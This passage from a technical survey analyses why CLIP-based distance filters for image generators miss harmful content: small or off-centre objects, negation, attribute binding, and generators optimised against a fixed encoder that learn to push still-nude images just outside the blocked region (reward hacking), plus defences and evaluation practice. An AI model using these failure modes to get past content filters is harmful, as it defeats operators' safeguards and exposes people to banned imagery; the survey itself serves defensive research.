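This gives 0.214 for w = 1, 0.185 for w = 2 and 0.169 for w = 3. With a threshold of 0.19, the rule misses the image once the street has about twice the weight of the explicit content. A threshold of 0.16 would catch all three mixtures but is only 0.04 above the score of the street alone.

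In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) explain why embeddings should add up in this way. A picture of a dog and a ball should score high with "dog" and "ball" and low with everything else. If the vectors of all concepts roughly cancel out when added together, the best direction for the picture is the sum of the dog and ball vectors, scaled to length 1. In photographs from COCO, the average similarity between a picture and the name of an object in it fell as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, it was about as low as the similarity between such names and images of random noise. Part of the fall may be because objects in crowded pictures tend to be small.

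### Small and off-centre objects

How much an object affects the embedding also depends on where it is in the picture. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches and computes a vector for each. In many versions, an extra vector called the class token collects information from the patches, and its final value becomes the embedding. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, found that the class token draws mainly on the centre of the picture.

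Researchers tested 17 CLIP-type encoders on photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. The encoder had to match each photograph with one of four captions, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The correct caption named both the object and the furniture, and two of the wrong ones named only one of them.

| Encoder | Correct, object near the centre | Correct, object off-centre |
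|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 46.0% |
| SigLIP (512-pixel input) | 97.1% | 69.6% |
| SuperCLIP ViT-L/16 | 60.9% | 11.8% |

All 17 encoders did worse on off-centre objects. OpenCLIP still did worse on them when the objects had a fixed size and were pasted onto textured backgrounds, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. In one example, "dog" was among the words that best described the embedding when a dog stood near the centre, but not when the dog was at the edge. The vectors of individual patches still reflected off-centre objects, so the loss occurs when CLIP condenses the patches into one embedding.

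An object's prominence also affects how well CLIP recognises it. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026), the ten categories that CLIP recognised worst were inconspicuous objects or ones that usually accompany something else. A hateful symbol on a jacket or a weapon lying on a table could easily be this kind of object.

A filter can also discard the edges of an image before encoding it. The usual preprocessing for CLIP shrinks the image until its shorter side fits, then keeps only the central square. For a 16:9 image, this removes 44 per cent of the width. Padding the image to a square avoids the loss but makes every object smaller.

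### Who does what to whom

If an embedding is the sum of the vectors for the concepts in a caption, it doesn't record which property belongs to which object. "A red car and a black ball" and "a black car and a red ball" both become car + ball + red + black, because the order of addition makes no difference. Kang and colleagues prove this for an idealised encoder in which a colour shifts the vector of every object in the same way. They give similar arguments for spatial relations.

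Real encoders do only slightly better than guessing on such distinctions. When the wrong caption differed from the right one only by swapping two objects, CLIP ViT-B/16 chose correctly 60.2 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. When four captions described different positions of the same two objects, it chose correctly 30.5 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent. A developer who bans "a soldier shooting a civilian" will therefore probably get a cap that also contains pictures of a civilian shooting a soldier, and perhaps of soldiers and civilians standing peacefully together. Raising the threshold to exclude those pictures would also exclude many of the pictures the developer meant to ban.

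Building the concept vector from separate parts is unlikely to help. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) describes a search test in which each query listed several objects with their colours, sizes and materials. Averaging the objects' separate text vectors into one query reduced recall among the first ten results from 0.230 to 0.094.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that a linear classifier can read from an image's embedding which attribute belongs to which object, even though the embedding's cosine with a caption hardly reflects it. A linear transformation trained on spatial relations raised accuracy on the test of positions from 31 to 54 per cent, but its training examples came from the same datasets as the test. Kang and colleagues trained a small network on synthetic scenes to score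 pairs of embeddings, and it reached only 25.4 per cent on the same kind of test. A rule that uses the raw cosine does not benefit from information that only a trained component can extract.

### Negation

CLIP-type encoders largely ignore words such as "no" and "without", partly because captions rarely mention what a picture lacks. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that at most 0.7 per cent of training captions contain a negation.

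*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with NegBench, a collection of 79,000 test examples. In one task, the encoder picks the true statement about an image from four options. OpenAI's CLIP was right 39 per cent of the time at best. On one set of photographs, it was right 82 per cent of the time when the true statement was about what the picture included, but only 3 per cent of the time when it was about what the picture did not include.

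The second result is far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because the error is systematic. Given a photograph of a dog, an encoder that ignores "not" will rank the false statement "This image does not include a dog" above the true statement "This image does not include a cat", because the photograph shows a dog and no cat. Increasing the image encoder from 86 million to 632 million weights didn't help.

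In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) criticise the other main task, finding an image that matches a caption containing a negation, because several images may match but only one counts as correct. They had a vision-language model judge the first image found. With CLIP, that image fitted the scene in 47.2 per cent of cases and both fitted the scene and lacked the excluded object in 40.3 per cent, so 85 per cent of the fitting images lacked the object. With NegCLIP, a version trained on harder captions, the figures were 62.0 and 53.1 per cent, or 86 per cent of the fitting images. NegCLIP's advantage came almost entirely from recognising scenes. The high shares are also weak evidence that either model understands negation, since most objects are missing from most pictures anyway.

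Using the vectors in a middle layer of CLIP's text encoder, a linear classifier could tell captions with a negation from those without one in at least 99 per cent of cases. Shifting the encoder's internal vectors in the direction that the classifier used to separate them raised the share of correct first results on a set of short queries from 44.9 to 54.3 per cent. *HANCLIP* (2026) trains encoders to handle negation, but in its strongest model the share of correct first results rose only from 43.75 to 46.29 per cent.

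The weakness with negation affects distance rules mainly through their text, because images contain no word for "not". A text filter may treat "a beach with no nude people" much like a request for nudity. A benign anchor such as "a street without violence" may point towards violence. SafeDiffusion-R1 reduced violent images even though some of its safe phrases were negated in this way, but positive wording such as "a peaceful street" would be safer.

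### Harms that depend on facts outside the output

The same image can be harmful in one case and harmless in another. An intimate portrait is acceptable on many services if its subject consented, but seriously harmful if not. Two people in edited photographs may look equally adult although one is 17 and the other 19. A face that seems invented may belong to a private person whose picture a user uploaded.

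Identical images have identical embeddings, so a distance rule must make the same decision in both cases. Even retraining the encoder wouldn't help here.

Suppose 5 of 100 intimate portraits were made without the subject's consent and nothing visible distinguishes them. Blocking all 100 wrongly blocks 95, and releasing all 100 wrongly releases 5. Blocking is better only if wrongly releasing a portrait is more than 19 times as bad as wrongly blocking one. A service may reasonably judge that it is and ban the whole category. Otherwise, it needs information from outside the image, such as proof of age or the consent of the person in an uploaded photograph.

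An image's purpose can matter in the same way. A picture of a wounded body may illustrate a medical lesson or a news report, or someone may send it to frighten a victim. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) present a distance-based method in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* and advise against using it alone for educational, medical, artistic or journalistic images. They recommend adding context-aware moderation or human oversight.

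### Concepts that a model can draw but not describe

Rules that examine only text can also miss harmful images, because an image generator may have learned to draw something without connecting it to its usual name. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) studied this in models that produce both text and images. They asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. The drawings failed about 6 per cent of the requirements on a checklist, and the descriptions 45 per cent.

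They then trained two smaller models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw 600 fictional people from their names. The portraits were accurate, but when asked about the same people's hair, eyes or accessories, the models did little better than guessing. Training had changed only the language part of each model, so separate storage in the image components can't explain the difference.

A final experiment tested a safeguard, using feet as a stand-in for harmful content. The researchers first taught Janus-Pro to draw feet in response to a rare expression. They then trained it on text alone to refuse requests for feet. It refused 89 per cent of requests that used ordinary words but only 24 per cent of those that used the rare expression. When they skipped the text reply and started image generation directly, the model could still draw feet.

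The experiment doesn't show how often text-based distance rules fail for this reason, because it tested refusal training, the researchers created the hidden association on purpose, and refusal rates varied widely between runs. But such rules depend on the same link between a concept and its name. A filter that stores the embedding of the usual name will catch a rare expression for the concept only if the text encoder places the two close together, and the generator can learn to associate the expression with the concept without any change to that encoder.

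Checking the finished image avoids this problem, because a picture of feet has the same embedding whatever words produced it. But the stored vector may still match the image poorly if it comes from text. Dhimoïla and colleagues decomposed the embeddings of CLIP and similar encoders into many directions and found that some were active only for images. Removing the directions specific to images or to text closed the modality gap without making the encoders worse at matching pictures with captions. A visual feature that appears only in the image-specific directions would therefore contribute little to an image's match with any phrase. For such features, the stored vector can come from example images instead.

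### Checking regions separately

If dilution is the problem, a filter can embed several regions of the image and use the highest similarity. In the first example, a region that contained only the harmful component would have a cosine of 1 with the concept, however much benign detail surrounded it.

Like extra anchors, extra regions add false alarms. With 100 regions per image and independent errors, the false-alarm rate per region must be about 0.01 per cent to keep false alarms at 1 per cent of harmless images. Cropping can also separate a weapon from the person being threatened with it.

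Comparing CLIP's patch vectors directly with a phrase doesn't work well. Kang and colleagues found that words for an object often had low similarity to the patches that showed it, so they trained a small network on the whole table of similarities between words and patches. Accuracy rose from 30.5 to 63.7 per cent on object positions and from 41.5 to 48.6 per cent on NegBench's COCO questions, but fell from 67.7 to 43.7 per cent on a test of recognising flowers.

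In *SORCE*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) computed several embeddings per image with a multimodal language model, which accepts both images and text. They collected 1,023 detailed photographs, each with a description of one small object that usually covered less than 10 per cent of the picture. They asked the model to summarise five parts of each photograph and compared the description with the closest summary vector. This found the right photograph much more often than methods with one embedding per image. Unlike the embeddings of separate crops, the summary vectors also stayed fairly close to the embedding of the whole scene, so they probably kept more of the context.

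The encoder in *ObjEmbed* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) finds up to 100 object regions in an image and computes a separate embedding for each, all in a single pass. It beat whole-image encoders by about 20 points on four tests of finding an image from a description of one part of it. Neither study tested a safety filter.

Yang and colleagues tested regional comparison for safety inside the image generator FLUX.1. Their method, UVR, compares the generator's internal vector for each patch with anchors taken from unsafe patches in two example images. It marks patches whose average similarity to the anchors is high enough, unmarks isolated ones, and weakens the influence of the prompt or reference image on those still marked. On 854 sexual prompts from I2P, UVR reduced the number of unsafe images from 207 to 40, while SLD reduced it to 46. On 1,039 adversarial prompts, UVR reduced the number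 from 449 to 97, while the next-best method reduced it to 193.

UVR was less successful with weapons, which still appeared in 40 per cent of images, down from 72 per cent. This result is uncertain because the researchers detected weapons with a CLIP similarity threshold, which may itself miss small or off-centre ones.

A service can also repair the harmful part of a finished image. *ReVision* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to find banned content and edits only that region. In a human study, the share of images in which people could recognise the banned content fell from 96 to 10 per cent. The 800 test images came from prompts that asked for fully visible subjects, and the prompts for scenes with several subjects also asked for even spacing and no overlap. The test therefore provides little evidence about small or partly hidden objects.

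### Newer encoders and several encoders together

Replacing CLIP with a newer encoder doesn't reliably help. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, from 2021, had the best off-centre accuracy and the smallest gap of the 17 encoders that Chew and colleagues tested. Several of the others were designed for finer detail.

They also tried two repairs that need no retraining. The first, drawing red boxes around detected objects, raised the off-centre accuracy of one encoder, EVA02 ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, from 33.5 to 73.5 per cent. It lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 from 31.9 to 21.8 per cent and left ViT-L/14 unchanged. The second repair makes the class token draw only on the patches and not on itself. It gave more consistent results but works only in encoders with a class token.

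Sakurai and colleagues suggested using several encoders together for T2S2 but didn't test this. If a filter blocks an image whenever any of its encoders flags it, adding an encoder can only reduce misses. How much it reduces them depends on how often the encoders miss different images.

Suppose the harmful object is central in half of all harmful images and off-centre in the other half. Two encoders each miss 5 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second, or 27.5 per cent overall. If their errors were unrelated across all harmful images, both would miss the same 7.6 per cent. If their errors are unrelated only within each group, both miss the same (0.05² + 0.5²) / 2, or 12.6 per cent. The second calculation is more realistic, since all 17 encoders did worse on off-centre objects. Combining a whole-image encoder with a regional one would probably help more than adding a second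 whole-image encoder. Either pairing could block up to 6 per cent of harmless images if each encoder wrongly flags 3 per cent.

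## What happens when a generator is optimised against a fixed encoder

The misses described so far happen by chance, when a generator produces something harmful whose embedding lies outside the forbidden region. Steering and training make such misses a larger share of the output, because both push the output's embedding out of the region, even if the output is still harmful.

### Judging with a score and optimising against it

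Suppose that, for a given prompt, a generator produces 98 nude figures and 2 clothed ones in every 100 images, and a distance rule catches 95 of the nudes. The rule works well as a classifier, missing only about 3 per cent of them. Now suppose a perfect steering method restricts the generator to images outside the blocked region, in their original proportions. Three of every five images are now nude, and all of them satisfy the rule. Discarding blocked images and retrying with new seeds has the same effect.

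Gradient optimisation is more likely to exploit a scorer's errors than picking the best of many samples. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) explains that picking from samples can find only images that the generator produces fairly often, while gradient optimisation can reach images that it would almost never produce unaided. Automatic scorers are least reliable on such unusual images. In one example, the prompt asked for a fly, and the program adjusted the starting noise to raise an automatic beauty score. The resulting image scored high but didn't show a fly.

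This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes the law as a common explanation of such failures. Machine-learning researchers call the result "reward hacking" when the measure is a reward used for training or optimisation.

### Misleading gradients

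A gradient gives the change to an image that alters the score fastest, and that change may be invisible to people. CLIP's usual input has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose that shifting each number by one brightness level out of 256, in the right direction, lowers the cosine with "nudity" by 0.0000004. Together, the shifts lower it by 0.06, say from 0.24 to 0.18. The picture looks the same but now falls outside a region with a threshold of 0.19. Gradients used to exploit a network in this way are called adversarial.

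Shen and colleagues argue that guidance from a network trained on clean images is especially prone to this problem. Classifiers trained on noisy images, which the original form of classifier guidance uses, have smoother gradients. To show why, they take a loss ℓ that never exceeds C in size but may change abruptly, and average it over random noise of standard deviation σ:

ℓ̂(x) = E[ℓ(x + σε)]

For any two images x and y, the averaged loss then satisfies

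|ℓ̂(x) − ℓ̂(y)| ≤ C · √(2 / (πσ²)) · ‖x − y‖

The factor in front of the distance is about 0.8C/σ. With C = 1 and σ = 0.5, moving the image by a distance of 0.01 can change the averaged loss by at most 0.016. With σ = 0.1 the limit is 0.08, and as σ approaches zero the limit disappears. Averaging helps because the clouds of noisy copies around two nearby images overlap almost completely, so the two averages are nearly the same. The gradient of the averaged loss can't change abruptly either. (The calculation in the paper's appendix limits its rate of change to 2C/σ², although the main text prints 2C/σ.)

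A classifier trained on noisy images only approximates this average, and the protection weakens towards the end of sampling, when little noise is left. A frozen encoder that scores a single clean-image estimate has no such protection at any step.

Shen and colleagues compared classifiers by starting from a random background and taking 1,000 gradient steps towards "cock" or "goldfinch", without a diffusion model. The result resembled the bird when they used a classifier trained on noisy images, but was an unrecognisable pattern when they used ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean images.

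They then used ResNet-50 to steer a diffusion model towards "indigo bird" and compared the loss at each step with the loss on 100 real photographs of the species. The guidance worked in one run and failed in another, but the loss still fell to a low level in the failed run. A developer therefore can't confirm success by watching the loss, though two runs are too few to tell how often such failures occur.

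### Same labels, different gradients

A network can also classify images accurately and still have useless gradients. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, repeat an earlier proof of this. Let a classifier give each class i a score hᵢ(x), and add the same function g(x) to all the scores. The probability of class i becomes

exp(hᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ + g) = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

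because exp(g) cancels. Every label and the training loss stay the same, but the gradient of each score changes by ∇g, which can be anything.

Classifier guidance normally follows the gradient of a log-probability, where g also cancels, so the two classifiers would steer an image identically. The proof is therefore less damaging to guidance than it seems, and more relevant to distance rules, which use raw cosines. If all of an image's cosines with captions rose by the same amount, the image-to-caption half of CLIP's loss would not change, but the hinge loss could. The caption-to-image half restricts such shifts, at least on images like those in the training data. A relative margin cancels them by subtracting one cosine from another.

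Suppose one class's score contains the extra term 0.001 · sin(10,000x), where x is a single pixel value. This term can change only the closest decisions, but its slope reaches 10 and could outweigh the useful part of the gradient, even when the optimiser uses log-probabilities. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe to optimise against.

Adversarial training makes such ripples costly. For each noisy training image, Kawar and colleagues' program searches for a small change that makes the classifier wrong, then trains the classifier to give the changed image its correct label. They used the resulting classifier to guide a diffusion model trained on ImageNet:

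| Guidance | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Precision here is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generated ones cover. In a survey with 5,018 answers, people preferred the adversarially trained classifier's image in 40.4 per cent of answers, preferred the ordinary classifier's in 32.4 per cent, and had no preference in the rest.

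These gains are modest, but the ordinary classifier had already been trained on noisy images. Adversarial training might help more with an encoder trained only on clean images. Kawar and colleagues left the study of CLIP to future work.

### Later findings on guidance

Later researchers found the same problem in other settings. *DocVCE* (2025), which alters images of documents to explain a classifier's decisions, reports that direct classifier guidance generally produces adversarial examples. To avoid this, it compares the classifier's gradient with the diffusion model's, patch by patch, and discards the classifier's gradient wherever the two point in very different directions.

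*Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) traces part of the problem to the clean-image estimate. The paper writes the noisy image as t · (clean image) + (1 − t) · (noise). If a network predicts the noise, recovering the clean image requires dividing by t, which multiplies the network's errors by (1 − t)/t. This factor is 9 at t = 0.1, when the image is mostly noise. A network that predicts the clean image directly avoids this multiplication.

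In a simple test, the training data lay along two crossed lines in a space of 512 dimensions. After strong guidance, 93.3 per cent of samples stayed near the lines when the network predicted clean data, but only 0.5 per cent did when it predicted noise. The gap was much smaller for full-sized image generators steered towards 143 bird species. At the same classifier accuracy, about 26.6 per cent, the FID against real photographs of the species was 32.9 for clean-image prediction and 38.1 for noise prediction. The two generators also differed in design, so the prediction method may not explain the whole gap. The result matters for T2S2 because T2S2 intervenes early and Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts noise.

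Optimisation can exploit an encoder's errors even when the images stay realistic. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) optimised Stable Diffusion's starting noise and text conditioning to find images on which two classifiers disagreed: a version of CLIP that classified by cosine similarity to class names, and an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The search found plausible pictures that CLIP confidently misclassified, labelling waffles as a "waffle iron", a stone bridge as a "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon". CLIP made the same errors on real photographs from the web, so these were ordinary mistakes in its matching and didn't depend on invisible patterns.

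T2S2 also changes the text conditioning, which should make pixel-level tricks harder. It could still produce a realistic nude picture with a low score, for example by adding background detail or moving the figure off-centre.

### Reward hacking during training

Steering runs for a few seconds on one image, whereas training can optimise a generator against the same scorer for thousands of steps. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* identifies the mismatch between a fixed reward model and a changing generator as one cause of reward hacking. Because the scorer is never corrected, training keeps rewarding the generator for any scoring error it finds.

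Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in January. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that produces both text and images, with four rewards:

- HPS, the version of CLIP tuned to human preferences that also supplies SafeDiffusion-R1's reward
- Grounding DINO, which detects whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a multimodal language model tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
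- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Training generally improved the scores most closely related to the chosen reward and often lowered others. With HPS, the beauty scores rose, but the images matched their prompts less well and became oversaturated. The HPS run's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of about 3,000 planned. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simpler scenes built around a single object.

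All four rewards led to structural errors such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To see why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had such errors and one that did not. HPS gave the image without errors a higher score in 108 pairs, barely more than chance. Grounding DINO scored it higher in 46 pairs and gave both images the same score in 143.

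Their remedy, ArtifactReward, is an additional reward equal to the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. A program refined the wording of the question with about 200 example images. ArtifactReward was right on 161 of the 202 pairs. The next table shows its effect on realism, scored by GPT-4o from 0 to 1, for versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

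| Reward used in training | 1B, reward alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, reward alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every comparison. Every reward made the smaller model's images more realistic than before training, but HPS and Grounding DINO each lowered realism in the larger model when used alone. Reward hacking may therefore depend on the strength of the generator, with a weak one gaining from an imperfect reward that harms a stronger one.

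### From seeking a high score to avoiding a region

Only two of the four rewards in this study used a CLIP-type encoder, and all four favoured high scores. The results therefore apply most directly to Kumar and colleagues' SafeDiffusion-R1, which trains a generator to score highly on HPSv2. Reward hacking may have contributed to the rise in that model's FID.

Training a generator to avoid a region should be less likely to cause runaway changes than training it to raise a preference score. A preference score can keep rising, so training may push colours and composition to extremes, whereas the hinge loss falls to zero at the region's edge and stops affecting the generator. HPS's bias towards bright colours shouldn't carry over either.

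Leaving a region is also easier than reaching a high score. An image with a cosine of 0.24 needs to drop by only a little over 0.05 to get below 0.19. Removing the nudity can achieve this, but so can removing the subject or adding clutter. The optimiser follows its gradients, and the shortest route may be a small change that leaves the harm visible.

In two experiments, generators degraded images to score better on their objectives. When Zhai and colleagues rewarded dark images, an earlier method called DNO (Direct Noise Optimization) produced almost completely black pictures and left out the white cat that one prompt asked for. *GuardPaint* (2026) trains a model on images labelled safe or unsafe, and for roughly the first 1,000 steps the model exploited its objective by smudging images. Neither experiment tested a CLIP region, but the hinge loss has the same weakness because it has no term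 for preserving the rest of the picture.

Optimising against a safety distance probably also causes the structural errors seen in Hong and colleagues' study, for the same reason. A distance from "nudity" doesn't measure whether a hand has five fingers, so the loss doesn't prevent these errors. Sakurai and colleagues saw blur and distorted shapes when T2S2 made repeated updates.

### Circular evaluation

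An evaluation is circular when it tests a method with the same model the method was optimised against. If T2S2's safety were measured by the share of images with a CLIP similarity below 0.19, T2S2 would score very well even if every image still showed nudity.

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) raises a related concern about classifier guidance. Following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on that classifier, and FID depends on features from another image classifier, so guidance might improve FID partly by exploiting weaknesses the two classifiers share. Classifier-free guidance, which Safe Latent Diffusion builds on, avoids this problem because it doesn't use an image classifier's gradient.

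T2S2 gets its safety signal from CLIP, and Sakurai and colleagues also use CLIP scores to check image quality. The overlap probably does little harm, because the CLIP score measures how well images match ordinary captions, and most of those images never trigger an update. The score also fell slightly with T2S2, so there is no sign that the overlap inflated it.

T2S2 measures safety with NudeNet and a language model judge. Its gradients come from neither, so these results are stronger evidence than any CLIP score. STG's main nudity results are weaker evidence, because STG used NudeNet both to steer the images and to score them.

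Grading with another version of the same encoder helps less. Shen and colleagues steered with CLIP-B/16 and graded with the larger CLIP-L/14 to avoid rewarding adversarial images. A pattern tuned to one network may well fail on the other, but OpenAI trained both in the same way, and both are likely to confuse "left of" with "right of" or overlook a small object. An optimiser that exploits a shared error will raise both scores.

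Lee and Lee used separate bird classifiers to steer the generator and to grade its images, and also compared the images with real photographs. The comparison matters because a classifier can accept a distorted image. Of the 17 recent papers on training-free guidance they surveyed, only two reported a measure that could detect such distortion.

An independent test of a safety rule needs a detector that wasn't used for steering, training or choosing the settings, preferably one with a different design and different training data. People should also inspect a random sample of the images that the rule accepts after optimisation, because the harmful images it misses are concentrated there. An error rate measured on ordinary images doesn't apply to these images, as the example with 98 nudes shows. If reviewers find no harmful images in a sample of 300, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident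 that less than 1 per cent of the accepted images are harmful.

The test should also measure realism and faithfulness to the prompt, since a completely black image would pass a check for nudity. It should cover several strengths of optimisation, because a method that works with three updates may start to exploit the encoder at thirty updates.

### How well the defences work

**Random augmentation** applies the encoder to several altered copies of the clean-image estimate and averages the gradients. Shen and colleagues used ten copies with random shifts, changes of size and colour, and missing patches. A pattern that depends on exact pixel values is unlikely to work on all ten copies. When they repeated the bird-gradient experiment with augmentation, ResNet-50 now produced something with the bird's colour and shape.

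On ImageNet, their method raised the CLIP-L/14 score to 27.7, compared with 25.9 for the best earlier method. They also changed how the step size is set, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from augmentation. Using ten augmented copies raised the time per denoising step only from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds. The researchers concede that adversarial gradients can't be eliminated completely without training.

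**Robust encoders** address the cause more directly, but the benefit measured in Kawar and colleagues' table is small. Replacing CLIP with an adversarially trained version would also require setting up the whole rule again. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) mentions a compromise in which a robust classifier restricts the gradients of an ordinary one. A distance rule could use this approach and keep its original encoder.

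**Penalties for leaving the original model** are the most common defence in training. They usually limit the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If p(x) is the original model's distribution, R(x) the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model has the distribution

p*(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(R(x) / β)

*GARDO* (2025) uses this formula to show that if two images were equally likely in the original model, the one with the higher reward becomes more common, however strong the penalty is. Suppose the worse image scores 0.02 higher. With β = 0.01, it becomes e², or about 7.4, times as common as the better one. With β = 0.1, it becomes only 1.2 times as common, but the stronger penalty reduces the effect of correct rewards by just as much.

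The same limit applies when the generator is trained to avoid a region. A nude picture just outside the region and a clothed one both have a loss of zero, so training doesn't change their relative frequency. The penalty discourages bizarre images, but not harmful images that the original model often produced and the encoder places outside the region.

Experiments partly support this. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty mainly slows reward hacking. Runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking when they reached similar rewards. The paper recommends training on several rewards at once, but combining two rewards solved only part of the problem in Hong and colleagues' study.

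Zhai and colleagues got better results by limiting how far the images drift. DNO already penalised unlikely starting noise, but Zhai and colleagues prove that similar noise doesn't guarantee similar images. Their method, MIRA, penalises an estimate of the KL divergence between the image distributions. On a set of animal prompts, it reduced the distance from the original model's images, measured by CMMD, from 0.281 to 0.063. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA to DNO in 80.3 per cent of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a separate user study on the stronger SDXL, the figure was only 55.75 per cent.

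MIRA also reached lower rewards than DNO, so its success doesn't contradict the finding about equal rewards. It may work largely by optimising less. GPT-4o compared MIRA with choosing the best of 50 ordinary samples, given the same computing time, and MIRA won only 53.3 per cent of the comparisons on beauty. Selecting among a model's normal outputs is therefore a strong alternative when acceptable images are common enough.

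*GuardPaint* has the most relevant result for safety training. Like the hinge loss, its penalty is zero for small changes. It applies only once the squared difference between the model's clean-image estimate and the original model's exceeds 0.02, and it grows quadratically from there. The penalty took effect between steps 1,000 and 1,500 and raised the loss from smudging enough to stop it.

**Early stopping** limits the damage by ending optimisation before the score and the real goal diverge. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports that the two typically improve together only briefly before image quality can start to fall. Hong and colleagues' HPS run collapsed after about 1,200 steps, and DNO's images drifted further from the original model's with each round of optimisation. None of these studies measured how much quality a fixed stopping rule would have saved. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning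 Diffusion Models* warns that hacking can appear very early, which may leave no good point to stop.

T2S2 stops updating when the loss reaches zero or it reaches its limit, which is a form of early stopping. In training, a developer has to use an independent detector or human reviewers to choose the stopping point, because the optimised score may keep rising while the images get worse.

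## Trained classifiers and models that read a written policy

A developer whose distance rule misses too much can train a classifier on the frozen embeddings, use a larger model to check each output against a written policy, or use a fast check to select cases for a slower one. Each option needs something a distance rule doesn't, usually labelled examples or more computing time.

### A linear classifier is a cap with a learned centre

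For an embedding v of length 1, a rule with concept vector c and threshold t forbids an output if

c · v > t

A linear classifier has a weight vector w and a constant b, and forbids an output if

w · v + b > 0

Dividing by the length of w turns this into cos(w, v) > −b / ‖w‖, so the classifier's forbidden region is also a cap. A phrase or a few examples determine the centre c of a distance rule's cap, whereas training sets w and b to separate labelled harmful outputs from labelled harmless ones. The learned centre needn't resemble any picture or phrase.

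Suppose three coordinates measure how much an image shows a person, bare skin and everything else. The concept vector for "a nude person" is (0.8, 0.6, 0), a clothed portrait is (0.9, 0.1, 0.42) and a nude in a crowded street is (0.5, 0.5, 0.71). The dot product with the concept vector is 0.78 for the portrait and 0.70 for the nude, so no threshold blocks only the nude. A classifier trained on such images could learn the weights w = (0, 1, 0), which give the portrait 0.1 and the nude 0.5.

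The image classifier Q16 is close to this design. According to Qu and colleagues, it compares an image's CLIP embedding with two vectors adjusted during training, one for acceptable images and one for unacceptable ones. This is a relative margin with the two vectors as learned anchors, and w is the difference between them.

Training a classifier can't recover information the encoder has discarded. As with a distance rule, images with identical embeddings get identical scores, even from a deeper network. If two images have embeddings u and v, a linear classifier with weights w gives them scores that differ by w · (u − v), which is at most ‖w‖ ‖u − v‖. If the embeddings are nearly identical, only very large weights can separate them, and large weights also amplify irrelevant differences. A classifier can use information that the cosine hardly reflects, such as which attribute belongs to which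 object, but it can't detect a weapon at the edge of a picture if the embedding contains no trace of it.

### Latent Guard

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) keeps the cosine threshold but trains a small layer to improve the vectors being compared. The filter uses the image generator's frozen text encoder to check prompts against a list of banned concepts. For each concept, the new layer weights the prompt's tokens by relevance and combines them into one vector. With the concept "murder", most of the weight in "a man gets murdered" should go to "murdered". Benign detail therefore dilutes this vector less than it would an ordinary embedding.

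A language model wrote the training prompts around 578 harmful concepts, then rewrote each prompt to remove the harm, for instance as "a man gets kissed". Training pulls a concept's vector towards the prompts that contain the concept and away from the harmless versions. The layer has 1.3 million weights and trains in about half an hour on one graphics card.

The table gives the share of prompts that each method classified correctly. Half the prompts were harmful, so guessing would score 0.5.

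| Method | Prompt names the concept | Prompt uses a synonym | Adversarial prompt | Prompt names a concept not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned words | 0.805 | 0.549 | 0.587 | 0.895 |
| Raw CLIP similarity | 0.628 | 0.557 | 0.504 | 0.672 |
| Language model with 7 billion weights | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.867 | 0.746 |
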